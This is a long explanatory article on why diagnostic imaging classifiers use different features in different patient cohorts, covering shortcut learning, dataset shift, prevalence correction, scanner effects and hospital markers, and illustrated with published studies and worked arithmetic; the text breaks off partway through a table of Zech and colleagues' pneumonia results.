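# Why diagnostic imaging models rely on different features in different patient cohorts, and what this means for moving them between hospitals

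## Background: what an imaging classifier learns and how it is tested

A diagnostic imaging classifier is a model that takes a medical image, such as a chest X-ray or a brain MRI, and returns the probability that the patient has a particular disease. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple calculations that use hundreds of thousands or millions of adjustable numbers called weights. To train a network, developers supply scans that doctors have already diagnosed, and an algorithm adjusts the weights until the network's probabilities fit the diagnoses. The developers don't specify which signs of disease the network should use.

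Those scans come from a cohort, a group of patients whose data one hospital or research study collected. Cohorts differ in patient age, disease severity and scanners, and networks trained on different cohorts may base their diagnoses on different parts of the image. This matters to any hospital that wants to use a model from elsewhere. The difference may mean that one of the networks relies on something unrelated to the disease. It may equally be a correct response to patients in whom the disease looks different.

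### Why training favours anything that predicts the label

Each training scan has a label, 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. The network returns a probability p that the patient has the disease, and a formula called the loss measures the error. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which equals −log p for a sick patient and −log(1 − p) for a healthy one. A sick patient adds about 0.1 to the total loss if p = 0.9 and 2.3 if p = 0.1. The training algorithm adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the total loss, and goes through the whole set of scans repeatedly, often dozens of times.

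The loss contains only the probability and the label, with no term for anatomy, so anything in the image that helps to separate the 1s from the 0s will lower it. This could be a shrunken hippocampus (a memory structure in the temporal lobe that loses volume in Alzheimer's disease) or a difference in brightness between two scanners. A "feature" is anything of this kind, including a pixel pattern, an anatomical region or a measured volume. A feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not a sign of the disease is a shortcut. For example, if every sick patient in a dataset went through one manufacturer's scanner and every healthy one through another's, a network could get a perfect training score by recognising the scanner, as *Tutorial on the development of AI models for medical image analysis* (2022) points out.

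Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained small, standard networks on knee X-rays to predict which patients avoided refried beans and which avoided beer. The networks reached an AUC of 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. According to Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, the networks had picked up cues such as differences in X-ray equipment and clinical site, and when the team blocked one cue, the networks learned another.

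The same thing happens with real diagnoses. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025), in *Mask of Truth*, blacked out a rectangle over the lungs in 93,203 chest X-rays from a public collection. Networks trained on what remained still reached an AUC of at least 0.85 for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) and 0.74 for pneumonia. A simple model given only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray reached 0.72 and 0.60, so the networks were getting additional information from the edges of the images. For effusion, some of this information may be legitimate, because the fluid collects in a space that a mask over the lungs may not cover completely, but that is harder to argue for pneumonia.

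Which features a network relies on depends on how easy they are to extract as well as how well they predict the label. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) varied these two properties separately and found that deep networks favoured the easily extracted feature, sometimes over a more predictive one. An imaging classifier can therefore rely on a conspicuous but moderately reliable cue instead of a faint but dependable sign of disease.

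Efthimiou, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Developing clinical prediction models*, advise against ruling out non-causal predictors in advance because such predictors can improve a model's performance, but add that they may carry over less well to other settings.

### How researchers test a classifier

A large network can memorise its training scans, so a high score on them is little evidence that it will work on new patients. Developers therefore test it on patients whose scans were not used in training. An internal test uses patients from the hospitals that supplied the training data, while an external test uses patients from other hospitals. A model that relies on a shortcut will usually still score well on an internal test, because the test patients went through the same scanners and hospital routines as the training patients. An external test can reveal the shortcut if it is missing or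 different at the new hospital.

Published papers use these terms inconsistently. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, count a test on patients from a later period as external, whereas Efthimiou and colleagues list a split by date of enrolment under internal validation. "Validation data" is even more ambiguous. Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024), in *TRIPOD+AI statement*, a reporting guideline for prediction models, warn that it can mean either the data used to tune a model or the data used to evaluate it. It is safest to check which hospitals the test patients came from.

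Van Calster and colleagues illustrate the standard measures with ADNEX, a model that estimates, before surgery, the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. ADNEX is not an image network, but the arithmetic is the same for any model that returns a probability. Its developers used data from 5,909 patients who joined between 1999 and 2012, and a later study tested it on 894 women who joined between 2015 and 2019. Guidance often recommends advanced surgery from a probability of 10% upwards. That threshold produced these counts:

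| | Malignant tumour | Benign tumour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability 10% or more | 414 | 164 | 578 |
| Probability below 10% | 20 | 296 | 316 |
| Total | 434 | 460 | 894 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the model flags, here 414 of 434, or 95%. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom it does not flag, here 296 of 460, or 64%. Both depend on the threshold. Lowering it would catch more cancers but send more women with benign tumours to advanced surgery. A threshold of 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one.

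A doctor with a flagged patient wants to know how likely that patient is to be ill. In this study, 414 of the 578 flagged patients were ill, or 72%. This figure depends heavily on prevalence, the share of examined patients who have the disease, which was 49% in the study. At a hospital with a prevalence of 10%, the figure would be about 23% with the same sensitivity and specificity.

AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with the disease above a randomly chosen patient without it. Pairing each of the 434 women who had a malignant tumour with each of the 460 who had a benign one gives 199,640 pairs. ADNEX gave the woman with cancer the higher probability in about 91% of them, for an AUC of 0.91.

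Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed rates of disease. ADNEX did less well on this measure, as the study found 23% more malignant tumours than the model's probabilities implied. The AUC cannot reveal this error because it depends only on how the model ranks patients. Van Calster and colleagues observe that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, although no woman would then reach the 10% threshold.

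### Three meanings of "relies on"

None of these measures shows which features produced the score. Researchers who write that a model "relies on" the hippocampus may mean any of three things, and switching between these meanings causes much confusion.

When researchers say the hippocampus is important for classifying scans, they may mean that it is informative, meaning that its appearance carries information about who has the disease in some population. This is a fact about patients and would be true even if nobody had trained a model. They may instead mean that a particular trained model uses the hippocampus, so that changing that part of the scan changes the output. Or they may mean that a heatmap, a picture of which parts of one image most influenced one prediction, highlights the hippocampus.

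In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) used health survey data on 25,535 people to distinguish whether a feature is informative from whether a model uses it. They trained a linear model on age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference to predict death within five years, and deliberately left out body mass index (BMI). They then used Shapley values to divide credit for each prediction among the features. A feature's Shapley value is the change in the model's expected output when that feature's value becomes known, averaged over every order in which the features could become known.

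Researchers can calculate that expected output in two ways. The first ignores the relationships between features, as if researchers set each one by hand. In a linear model, a feature's credit is then β(x − μ), its weight times its difference from the average, so BMI, which has no weight in the model, gets zero. The second keeps the relationships. Knowing a person's BMI then changes the likely waist measurement, which changes the prediction, so BMI gets credit even though the model never uses it. Chen and colleagues regard both calculations as correct answers to different questions. The first suits someone who wants to know what this model does, and the second suits someone who wants to know about the population.

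Many features in medical images are correlated. Neighbouring pixels are nearly identical, and a disease that shrinks one side of the brain often shrinks the other. A network may need only one of a group of correlated features, and which one it uses can depend on chance during training. In the mathematics of *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), random choices during training can make any one of a group of equally correlated features rank highest in some model. The paper concludes that no importance ranking can then be faithful, stable and complete at once.

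A highlighted area can also mislead readers about what a model uses. Sourget and colleagues trained networks to detect glaucoma, an eye disease, in photographs of the retina. Clinicians diagnose it by comparing the proportions of the parts of the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. The size of the disc alone is not a sign. Networks that received only the disc reached an AUC of 0.78, and networks that received everything except the disc reached 0.58 at best, as a clinician would hope. The researchers then enlarged the visible window around the disc in the images of one class only. Even at the smallest enlargement, the AUC of the disc-only network rose to 1.0, so the network was evidently sensitive to size. A heatmap could therefore highlight the optic disc, as an ophthalmologist would expect, while the model was using a property of the disc that ophthalmologists would not accept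 as a sign of glaucoma.

### How a heatmap becomes a score for a brain region

An early and influential way to list the regions a trained network relies on comes from Alzheimer's research. *Layer-wise relevance propagation for explaining deep neural network decisions* (Böhle, Eitel and colleagues, 2019) used 969 MRI scans of 193 patients and 151 healthy controls from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a public-private study that began in 2003. The network correctly classified 87.96% of the scans in an internal test on 30 patients and 30 controls from the same study.

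Layer-wise relevance propagation, their heatmap method, works backwards from the output. It treats the network's score for Alzheimer's as a quantity of relevance and hands it back, layer by layer, until it reaches the voxels, the three-dimensional pixels of the scan. Each node in the network divides its relevance among the nodes that fed it, in proportion to how far each one pushed it up:

R(i) = Σ over j of [ z⁺(i, j) / Σ over k of z⁺(k, j) ] × R(j)

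R(j) is the relevance of node j, and z⁺(i, j) is the positive input it received from node i. Total relevance stays constant from layer to layer. If a node with relevance 0.9 received inputs of 2, 1 and −1, it passes back 0.6, 0.3 and 0. Setting the parameter β above 0 makes negative inputs count too. With β = 1, the same node passes back 1.2, 0.6 and −0.9, which still add up to 0.9. Böhle and colleagues mainly used β = 0 and found that higher values gave sparser maps.

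Guided backpropagation, which measures how much the output would change if a voxel changed, produced maps that were bright for both patients and healthy controls. The relevance maps were much brighter for patients than for controls.

To turn a map into scores for regions, the team warped every scan onto a standard template brain and laid an atlas over it, which assigns each voxel to a named region. They calculated three scores per region. Invented numbers for a small region of 4,000 voxels and a large one of 100,000 show how the scores differ:

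| Score | Calculation | Small region | Large region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Total relevance in the region | 20 | 100 |
| Density | Sum ÷ number of voxels | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| Gain | Sum ÷ the average control's sum | 20 ÷ 4 = 5 | 100 ÷ 80 = 1.25 |

The large region ranks first on the sum but not on the other two scores. In the real data, the sum mostly tracked region size. Gain ranked parts of the temporal lobe highest, including the hippocampus and the amygdala, which fits what was already known about Alzheimer's. Among correctly classified patients, higher relevance in the hippocampus was associated with a smaller hippocampus (a correlation of −0.56), but guided backpropagation showed no such link.

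Heatmaps varied widely between patients. Among the patients the network scored above 90%, Böhle and colleagues picked the two with the most dissimilar maps. The temporal lobe dominated one map, and mainly frontal areas dominated the other. The researchers suggest that the network may have picked up subtypes of the disease. That is possible, but they chose the pair for its contrast, and there is no ground truth for checking a heatmap.

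Six years later, Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025), in *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, used the same heatmap method on ADNI again to see what networks use in brain scans. They matched 990 scans of patients with 990 of controls by age and sex, and trained one network design on eight versions of the images. Skull-stripping, a routine step in which software deletes everything outside the brain, raised average accuracy from 71% to 82%. Reducing the stripped images to pure black and white, which removes the contrast between grey and white matter, left accuracy between 78% and 82%. The heatmaps showed relevance concentrated along the edge of the brain.

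Tinauer and colleagues call this a shortcut that the software created. The term is debatable, because brains do shrink in Alzheimer's and the outline reflects some of that shrinkage, so the feature is informative. Their stronger criticism is that the networks made little use of changes in the tissue itself.

Networks with similar accuracy also had different relevance maps. Those trained on ordinary skull-stripped images and those trained on one of the black-and-white versions both averaged about 82% accuracy. But when the researchers compared the two kinds of network using the same split of patients and the same starting weights, the areas holding the top 10% of relevance overlapped by only 16%.

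### When two cohorts give different regions

A change of patients might move the important regions as far as a change in image processing can. Li, Dvornek and colleagues (2018), in *Brain Biomarker Interpretation in ASD Using Deep Learning and fMRI*, trained networks to distinguish people with autism from controls by functional MRI, which tracks brain activity through blood oxygen. They replaced one atlas region at a time with the same region from other people's scans and measured how far the prediction moved, rather than drawing heatmaps. Their first cohort, 82 children with autism and 48 controls, watched moving points of light in the scanner. The second, 41 people with autism and 54 controls, lay at rest. Frontal regions and the precuneus, an area towards the back of the brain, mattered in both cohorts, but the researchers reported that visual regions mattered only in the first.

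Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the visual task, which is sensible. But they also list regions related to "viewing and moving" among the important ones for the resting cohort, which doesn't fit that explanation well. The test set for the resting cohort held ten people, and its network started from the first network's weights. When two cohorts yield different important regions, the model may be wrong, the patients may differ, or the result may be due to chance.

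## Dataset shift: what changes when the hospital changes

The two autism cohorts differed in what people did in the scanner. Hospitals can differ in this way too, and also in their patients, machines and diagnostic habits. The joint distribution of images and diagnoses is the probability of each combination of the two. Dataset shift is any difference between this distribution in a model's training data and in the place where doctors use the model. Only some kinds of shift justify two networks using different features.

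### Two ways to write the same distribution

Let X be the image and Y the diagnosis. The probability of a particular image together with a particular diagnosis has two equivalent forms, in which the vertical bar means "given":

P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y|X) = P(Y) × P(X|Y)

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a white patch in the lung on their chest X-ray, and 60 of those 100 have pneumonia. The share with both is 10% × 60%, or 6%. Starting from the diagnosis gives the same answer. If 80 of the 1,000 patients have pneumonia and 60 of those 80 show the patch, the share with both is 8% × 75%, again 6%.

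The two forms are useful because a change of hospital may alter one factor but not the other. The form that suits a task depends on where the labels come from. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) proposes asking whether the label would have been different if someone had digitally edited the image first. A doctor who looks at a picture of a mole and writes "suspicious" might have written something else about an edited picture, so the image causes the label and the natural form is P(X)P(Y|X). Editing the picture would not change a biopsy result. In that case the disease causes the appearance of the image, and the natural form is P(Y)P(X|Y). Labels from radiology reports are harder to place, because the radiologist may also have seen blood tests.

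The image is also an imperfect measurement of the patient's true anatomy, which Castro and colleagues call Z. Including Z separates a change in the patients from a change in the machine. The main types of shift are then:

| Type | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(X), the mix of images | P(Y\|X) | The new hospital scans older people, but a given image implies the same risk |
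| Prevalence shift | P(Y), the share of patients who are ill | P(X\|Y) | A model from a specialist clinic moves to a screening programme |
| Concept shift | P(Y\|X), the label that a given image receives | P(X) | Radiologists at the new hospital use a stricter definition of an enlarged heart |
| Acquisition shift | P(X\|Z), the image that a given anatomy produces | Anatomy and diagnosis | The new hospital has a different scanner |

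A change in prevalence also alters P(Y|X), because the same white patch is less likely to mean pneumonia where pneumonia is rare. In this table, concept shift means that the label has changed meaning. Castro and colleagues call this "annotation shift" and refer to covariate shift as "population shift". They add a fifth type, manifestation shift, in which the disease looks different in the body, for example because patients are more severely ill or have another subtype.

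Most real moves between hospitals combine several types of shift. Moffett, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, applied a classifier trained at Duke University to mammograms from Emory University and from iCAD, a company that sells mammography software. They judged all five types relevant. Emory's patients were younger than Duke's, and 26% of its test images showed cancer, compared with 46% at Duke and nearly all at iCAD. About 80% of Duke's test images came from GE machines, while all of Emory's came from Hologic machines. One radiologist labelled the Duke masses, and several labelled the others. Moffett and colleagues had no direct evidence of manifestation shift, but thought it likely because the training set contained only 516 images.

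### Why the best features depend on the hospital

Training lowers the average loss on the training scans. Suppose that 60 of every 100 patients whose scans look a certain way are ill. If the network gives them all a probability p of being ill, their average cross-entropy loss is −0.6 log p − 0.4 log(1 − p), which is smallest at p = 0.6. The output that minimizes the loss for any image is therefore P(Y|X), the probability of disease given that image, at the training hospital. Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021) point out in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* that this approach assumes future patients will come from the same population as the training patients.

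Bayes' rule shows how features enter the calculation. Odds are a probability divided by one minus that probability, so 50% is odds of 1 and 20% is odds of 0.25. For any image:

odds of disease given X = [P(Y=1) / P(Y=0)] × [P(X|Y=1) / P(X|Y=0)]

The first bracket contains the prevalence, and the second is the likelihood ratio, which contains all the information from the image. A feature is useful to the extent that it moves the likelihood ratio away from 1.

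A different scanner can change how much weight a model should give each feature, even when the disease is the same. Suppose two measurements help identify Alzheimer's disease: shrinkage of the hippocampus and enlargement of the ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces in the brain. Each has a bell-shaped distribution with the same variance in patients and controls, and the two are independent once the diagnosis is known. The ideal model is then a weighted sum, where each measurement's weight is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the variance. Hospital B's scanner shows the edges of the hippocampus less clearly, which doubles the variance of that measurement and so halves its weight. The ventricles are equally clear on both scanners, so their weight stays the same.

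| Measurement | Difference between groups | Variance at A | Best weight at A | Variance at B | Best weight at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hippocampus | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Ventricles | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |

The best model for hospital A relies most on the hippocampus, while the best model for hospital B relies most on the ventricles. At hospital B, A's model would put too much weight on the hippocampal measurement, which is noisy there.

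Prevalence, by contrast, changes only the first bracket, so the ideal weights stay the same. A difference in prevalence alone is therefore not a good reason for two networks to use different features, although a cohort with few sick patients gives a noisier estimate of which features matter.

In covariate shift, an intermediate case, P(Y|X) is the same at both hospitals, so a model that has learned it correctly remains the best one. A model too simple to learn it everywhere will fit the region where most training patients lie. Dockès and colleagues demonstrated this by predicting who smoked among participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study. They trained models on 90,000 people and tested them on 9,000, and the models did worse when the two groups differed in age. Giving more weight to training examples that resembled the test group helped a simple linear model but made a more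 flexible one worse. Weighting cannot help if a group is missing from the training data, as when a dataset for predicting heart failure contains only men.

### Correcting for a change in prevalence

Prevalence shift is the easiest type to correct. If only the prevalence has changed, from p in the training data to p′ at the new hospital, the likelihood ratio is the same at both and the old prevalence odds can be exchanged for the new:

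new odds = old odds × [p′ / (1 − p′)] / [p / (1 − p)]

Suppose a model trained on a cohort in which 30% of patients were ill gives a patient a 50% chance of disease, which is odds of 1. The prevalence odds in that cohort were 0.30/0.70, or 0.429. In a screening programme where 1% of people are ill, they are 0.01/0.99, or 0.0101. For the same image, the odds of disease there are 1 × 0.0101/0.429 = 0.0236, a probability of about 2.3%, so the doctor should interpret it very differently.

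The same arithmetic governs yes-or-no results. Suppose a model has a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.90 at both places, and each place scans 1,000 people:

| | Prevalence 30% | Prevalence 1% |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 300 | 10 |
| Of these, flagged by the model | 270 | 9 |
| Healthy people flagged by the model | 70 | 99 |
| Share of flagged people who are ill | 270 of 340, or 79% | 9 of 108, or 8% |

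Even if only 8% of flagged patients have the disease, a flag may be worth acting on when the next test is cheap and harmless, since it raises the probability of disease from 1% to 8%. But a hospital that expects four in five flagged patients to be ill will find that fewer than one in ten are.

*Prediction of significant prostate cancer in biopsy-naïve men* applies this correction to a model that combines an MRI score with clinical measurements such as age and prostate volume. Prevalence was 45.6% in the model's development cohort and 24.5% in the cohort behind the risk calculator chosen for comparison. The researchers subtracted the logarithm of the old prevalence odds from the model's formula and added the logarithm of the new ones, which turns a predicted 50% into about 28%. Every predictor kept its weight, so the ranking of patients stayed the same. The researchers caution that the method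 relies on assumptions about the characteristics of the two populations.

Developers can also create a prevalence shift themselves. Both Castro and colleagues and Dockès and colleagues warn about balancing the training data, for example by showing a network as many sick patients as healthy ones when the disease is rare. Otabor, Hassan and colleagues (2026) describe such a mismatch in *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease*. They tested a model that uses electrical heart recordings, not images, on 45,878 patients at a Boston hospital. Its average predicted probability of aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, was 40%, but only 5% of patients had the condition. The model overestimated just as badly on its own benchmark data, so the move to a new hospital didn't cause the error. Otabor and colleagues largely removed the error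 by applying the formula above with p = 0.5 and p′ equal to the prevalence in the original training data, which required no diagnoses from the new hospital.

*Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) reports that, across 30 medical image classification tasks, a change in prevalence could leave a model miscalibrated, make its old decision threshold a poor choice and make common performance scores misleading.

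The correction for prevalence is valid only if sick patients look the same at both hospitals, and healthy patients do too. In that case the AUC stays the same, because it doesn't depend on the proportion of patients who are ill. If the AUC falls at a new hospital by more than chance would explain, something other than prevalence has changed.

### Scanners, settings and software

Differences between scanners are an obvious possible cause of dataset shift. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, ran one commercial AI product on 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss screening programme that used machines from three manufacturers. The product scores each mammogram from 0 to 100. They chose the single threshold that worked best overall, 23, and it flagged 23.5% of mammograms from the Siemens machines, 22.7% from GE and 5.0% from Philips.

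The AI gave lower scores to images from Philips machines, including those that showed cancer, even though radiologists had found cancer in 5.7 of every 1,000 women scanned on them, at least as high a rate as on the other machines. At the common threshold, it flagged 21 of the 33 cancers that radiologists had found on Philips machines and 78 of the 82 on the other two. The difference in scores remained after the researchers adjusted for age, breast density and other characteristics. According to an executive of iCAD, which makes the product, most of its training images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines.

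Setting a separate threshold for each machine helped only partly. With a threshold of 16 for Philips, the AI flagged 25 of the 33 cancers. That result is probably a little optimistic, since the researchers chose the thresholds on the same mammograms they used to measure performance. A lower threshold can compensate for scores that are all too low, but it can't recover information the model fails to extract from unfamiliar images. Blum and colleagues suggest that some machines may be unsuitable for the AI.

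Mammography systems differ in more than their make. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* covered 498 systems, most of those in the UK breast screening programme, and found differences in image-processing software, settings, X-ray dose and physical components. Software versions also changed over time, so acquisition shift can occur at a hospital that never buys a new machine. The audit did not measure the effect on AI, but *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a shift that required researchers to reset the threshold in a trial deployment of Google's mammography AI at 12 screening sites.

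It is usually hard to tell a scanner effect from a difference in patients. *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* (Lasko, Strobl and Stead, 2023) describes a retinal model whose two-stage design made this easier. The first stage marked the layers of tissue in a scan, and the second used the marked layers to recommend whether to refer the patient to a specialist. The error rate was 5.5% in the internal test and 46% on images from another type of scanner. When the developers retrained only the first stage, using images from the new scanner, the error rate fell to 3%. The relationship between anatomy and referral still held, so the failure lay almost entirely in how the first stage marked the tissue.

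### Labels that change their meaning

A model's measured accuracy also depends on who or what supplied the diagnoses. Reading hundreds of thousands of X-rays again is expensive, so the large public collections use software to extract findings from radiologists' reports. Outsiders can't always check these findings. For ChestX-ray14, a collection of 112,120 X-rays, neither the reports nor the extraction software is public, as *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes.

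Chandrashekar, Goethert and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Shift Analysis in Chest Radiographs Classification*, show how much the choice of software matters. They took a network trained on MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of X-rays from hospital inpatients in Boston, and tested it on 259,361 X-rays of outpatients in the Veterans Affairs (VA) health system in the same city. About half the MIMIC-CXR patients were men, compared with 93% of the VA patients. The researchers extracted VA labels in two ways: with CheXpert, which follows hand-written rules, and with CheXbert, a language model. Five of the 14 findings show the range of results, given here as AUCs:

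| Finding | MIMIC-CXR, unseen patients | VA, CheXpert labels | VA, CheXbert labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Pneumonia | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Fracture | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum (the heart and central chest) | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

The last two columns come from the same network and the same X-rays. For an enlarged heart, the move to the VA appeared to lower AUC by 0.04, but replacing the software that extracted labels from the reports raised it by 0.11. For an enlarged cardiomediastinum, CheXpert marked 33,970 positive cases and CheXbert only 7,466. No radiologist reread the X-rays, so we can't tell which set of labels is more accurate.

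Chandrashekar and colleagues are too reassuring when they conclude that the shift was minimal for most findings. They base this on only two of the 14 differences in AUC being statistically significant, but the MIMIC-CXR comparison group had only 293 patients, so a real difference could easily fail to reach significance. The AUC for fractures fell by almost 0.1, to 0.62, yet the drop was not statistically significant. The AUC for 12 of the findings also dropped in VA X-rays from 2020 to 2022. The pandemic may be responsible, but the researchers didn't test this.

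Castro and colleagues distinguish labels assigned by looking at an image from labels that come from the disease, which helps to interpret the breast-mass results. The Duke model first classifies the edge of a mass as smooth, blurred or spiky, then uses this to estimate whether the mass is cancer. The edge labels are a radiologist's judgement, while the cancer labels came from biopsies. At Emory, the AUC for edges fell from 0.95 to 0.63, and the AUC for cancer fell from 0.84 to 0.74, with overlapping confidence intervals. Moffett and colleagues think that disagreement between radiologists explains part of the fall for edges, and they regard the cancer results as more reliable.

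The model still used the same regions, however. At Duke, 94% of its strongest activity lay inside the box that a radiologist had drawn around the mass, and at Emory the figure was 100%. Emory's boxes were looser, which raises its figure, but there was no sign that the model had switched to the background. It lost accuracy even though it used the right region, so agreement on the important region is not enough to show that a model will work at a new hospital.

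### Avoidable causes and causes built into care

Lasko and colleagues divide the reasons for failure at a new hospital into experimental ones, which developers can control, and inherent ones, which arise from how hospitals produce data. An early example is the probabilistic model that Homer Warner built in 1961 to diagnose congenital heart disease, which failed on data from elsewhere.

They list four experimental causes. The first is overfitting, in which a model learns patterns that occurred in the training data by chance. The second is leakage, in which a model learns from information that won't be available in practice or that is shared between the training and test sets. The developers of CheXNet, a chest X-ray network, originally divided their data by image instead of by patient, so the same person could appear in both sets. They corrected this, but the network still did poorly at other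 hospitals.

The third cause is a difference in definitions, like the one between CheXpert and CheXbert. The fourth is using a model to answer a question it was not trained for. Researchers in the 1990s trained a model to predict which pneumonia patients would survive with normal hospital care, hoping to learn whom they could safely send home. Patients with asthma had a low risk of death in the data because doctors tended to send them straight to intensive care. The prediction was accurate, but sending those patients home because of it would have been dangerous.

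The inherent causes are harder to remove. One is that the causes of disease, such as diet, genetics and exposure to chemicals or medicines, vary from place to place, which changes how common the disease is. The other is local clinical workflow. Staff decide which patients to scan, when and on which machine, and these decisions reflect the doctor's suspicions as well as the hospital's equipment and finances. The image therefore contains information about those decisions. Lasko and colleagues argue that a powerful model can learn the clinical significance of which machine took a chest X-ray.

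Lasko and colleagues don't regard it as cheating when a model infers who ordered an X-ray and why. Radiologists also want to know these things, and inferring them improves the model's predictions at its own hospital. But the same inference may be wrong elsewhere, and unlike a radiologist, the model can't ask how the new hospital works. Lasko and colleagues believe that inherent causes account for many failures, though they know of no experiment that has measured the share. In 2018, John Zech and colleagues showed directly, using pneumonia classifiers at three hospital systems, that networks can recognise a hospital from the pixels alone.

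## Markers of the hospital and of treatment that stand in for disease

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia was far more common in one of them:

| Source | X-rays | Labelled as pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai Hospital | 42,396 | 34.2% |
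| National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center | 112,120 | 1.2% |
| Indiana University Network for Patient Care | 3,807 | 1.0% |

This gap is partly due to differences between the patients. Most of Mount Sinai's X-rays came from portable machines, which staff use for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, whereas all of Indiana's patients were outpatients. The labels also contribute, because the software that read Mount Sinai's reports counted pneumonia even when the radiologist had mentioned it only as a possibility. Whatever the cause, a network that can tell these hospitals apart can use this gap to predict the label.

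### From a mark in the corner to a diagnosis

Radiology technicians place a small metal letter at the edge of the X-ray to mark left or right, and the letters differ between hospitals. If a network trains on X-rays from both Mount Sinai and the NIH, detecting Mount Sinai's letter helps it predict pneumonia, because the Mount Sinai images have a one-in-three chance of pneumonia and the NIH images have a chance of about one in 80. Training therefore strengthens the connection between the letter's detector and the diagnosis.

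Bayes' rule shows how much knowing the hospital changes the probability of pneumonia. The prevalence odds are 0.52 at Mount Sinai and 0.012 at the NIH, about 43 times lower. If an X-ray has a hazy patch with a likelihood ratio of 3, the probability of pneumonia is 61% at Mount Sinai and 3.5% at the NIH. A network that recognises the hospital and outputs these two probabilities will have a lower loss than one that outputs the same probability for both. Its probabilities are correct as long as the patients come from those two hospitals and the labels keep their meaning. At a third hospital, its output will depend partly on which training hospital the image resembles.

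Removing the letters from the X-rays would not have hidden which hospital they came from. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the source of an X-ray, and on unseen images it was right for 99.95% of those from the NIH, 99.98% from Mount Sinai and 95.6% from Indiana. They then divided 100 NIH images into 49 squares each. On average, about 36 squares per image were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty, although the corners and the letters contributed most. The researchers suggest that scanner settings, image processing and file compression may all leave traces in the image.

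Some of these traces are invisible to people. In *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024) randomly shuffled the pixels of each image, which destroys the anatomy and leaves only the overall mix of light and dark. A network trained on shuffled X-rays from a public COVID-19 collection still reached an AUC of 0.80, and one trained on shuffled images from MIMIC-CXR reached 0.63. The mix of light and dark could reflect disease, since fluid makes the lungs look whiter, but both networks scored only 0.50 to 0.53 on shuffled X-rays from other sources, so most of what they had learned was specific to the training data.

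### What the pooled score was made of

Zech and colleagues trained one pneumonia network on NIH data, one on Mount Sinai data and one on both, and tested each on unseen images. These are the AUCs:

| Training data | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
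| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals had by far the highest score, an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled internal test, but on each hospital's data separately it did no better than the network trained on that hospital alone.

The extra points follow from the definition of AUC, which is the chance that a model ranks a random image with pneumonia above a random image without it. Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the images with pneumonia, and the NIH supplied 80% of those without. In 73% of such pairs, the pneumonia image is therefore from Mount Sinai and the other is from the NIH. A rule that ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image gets these pairs right. In another 25% of pairs, both images come from the same hospital, and the rule can only guess. It gets the remaining 2% wrong. Its AUC is therefore 0.73 plus half of 0.25, or about 0.86, although it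 uses no information about the lungs. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this rule on their test images.

Replacing the coin toss with the pooled network's own AUC within each hospital (0.805 and 0.733) raises the overall AUC to 0.93, almost exactly what the pooled network scored. This is what one would expect from a network that sorts the images by hospital and then detects pneumonia about as well as the other two networks do.

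This affects how to interpret the statistically significant fall from 0.931 internally to 0.815 in Indiana. The pooled network had the highest score of the three in Indiana. Its internal score was too high because it included credit for telling the hospitals apart, which is useless to a doctor, who already knows which hospital the patient is in. The order of the three networks in Indiana is uncertain, because Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia and the 95% confidence interval for the 0.815 runs from 0.745 to 0.885.

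The researchers tested the explanation by building five training cohorts that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. Each cohort contained 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from the NIH, and 5% of its patients had pneumonia.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | Internal AUC | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
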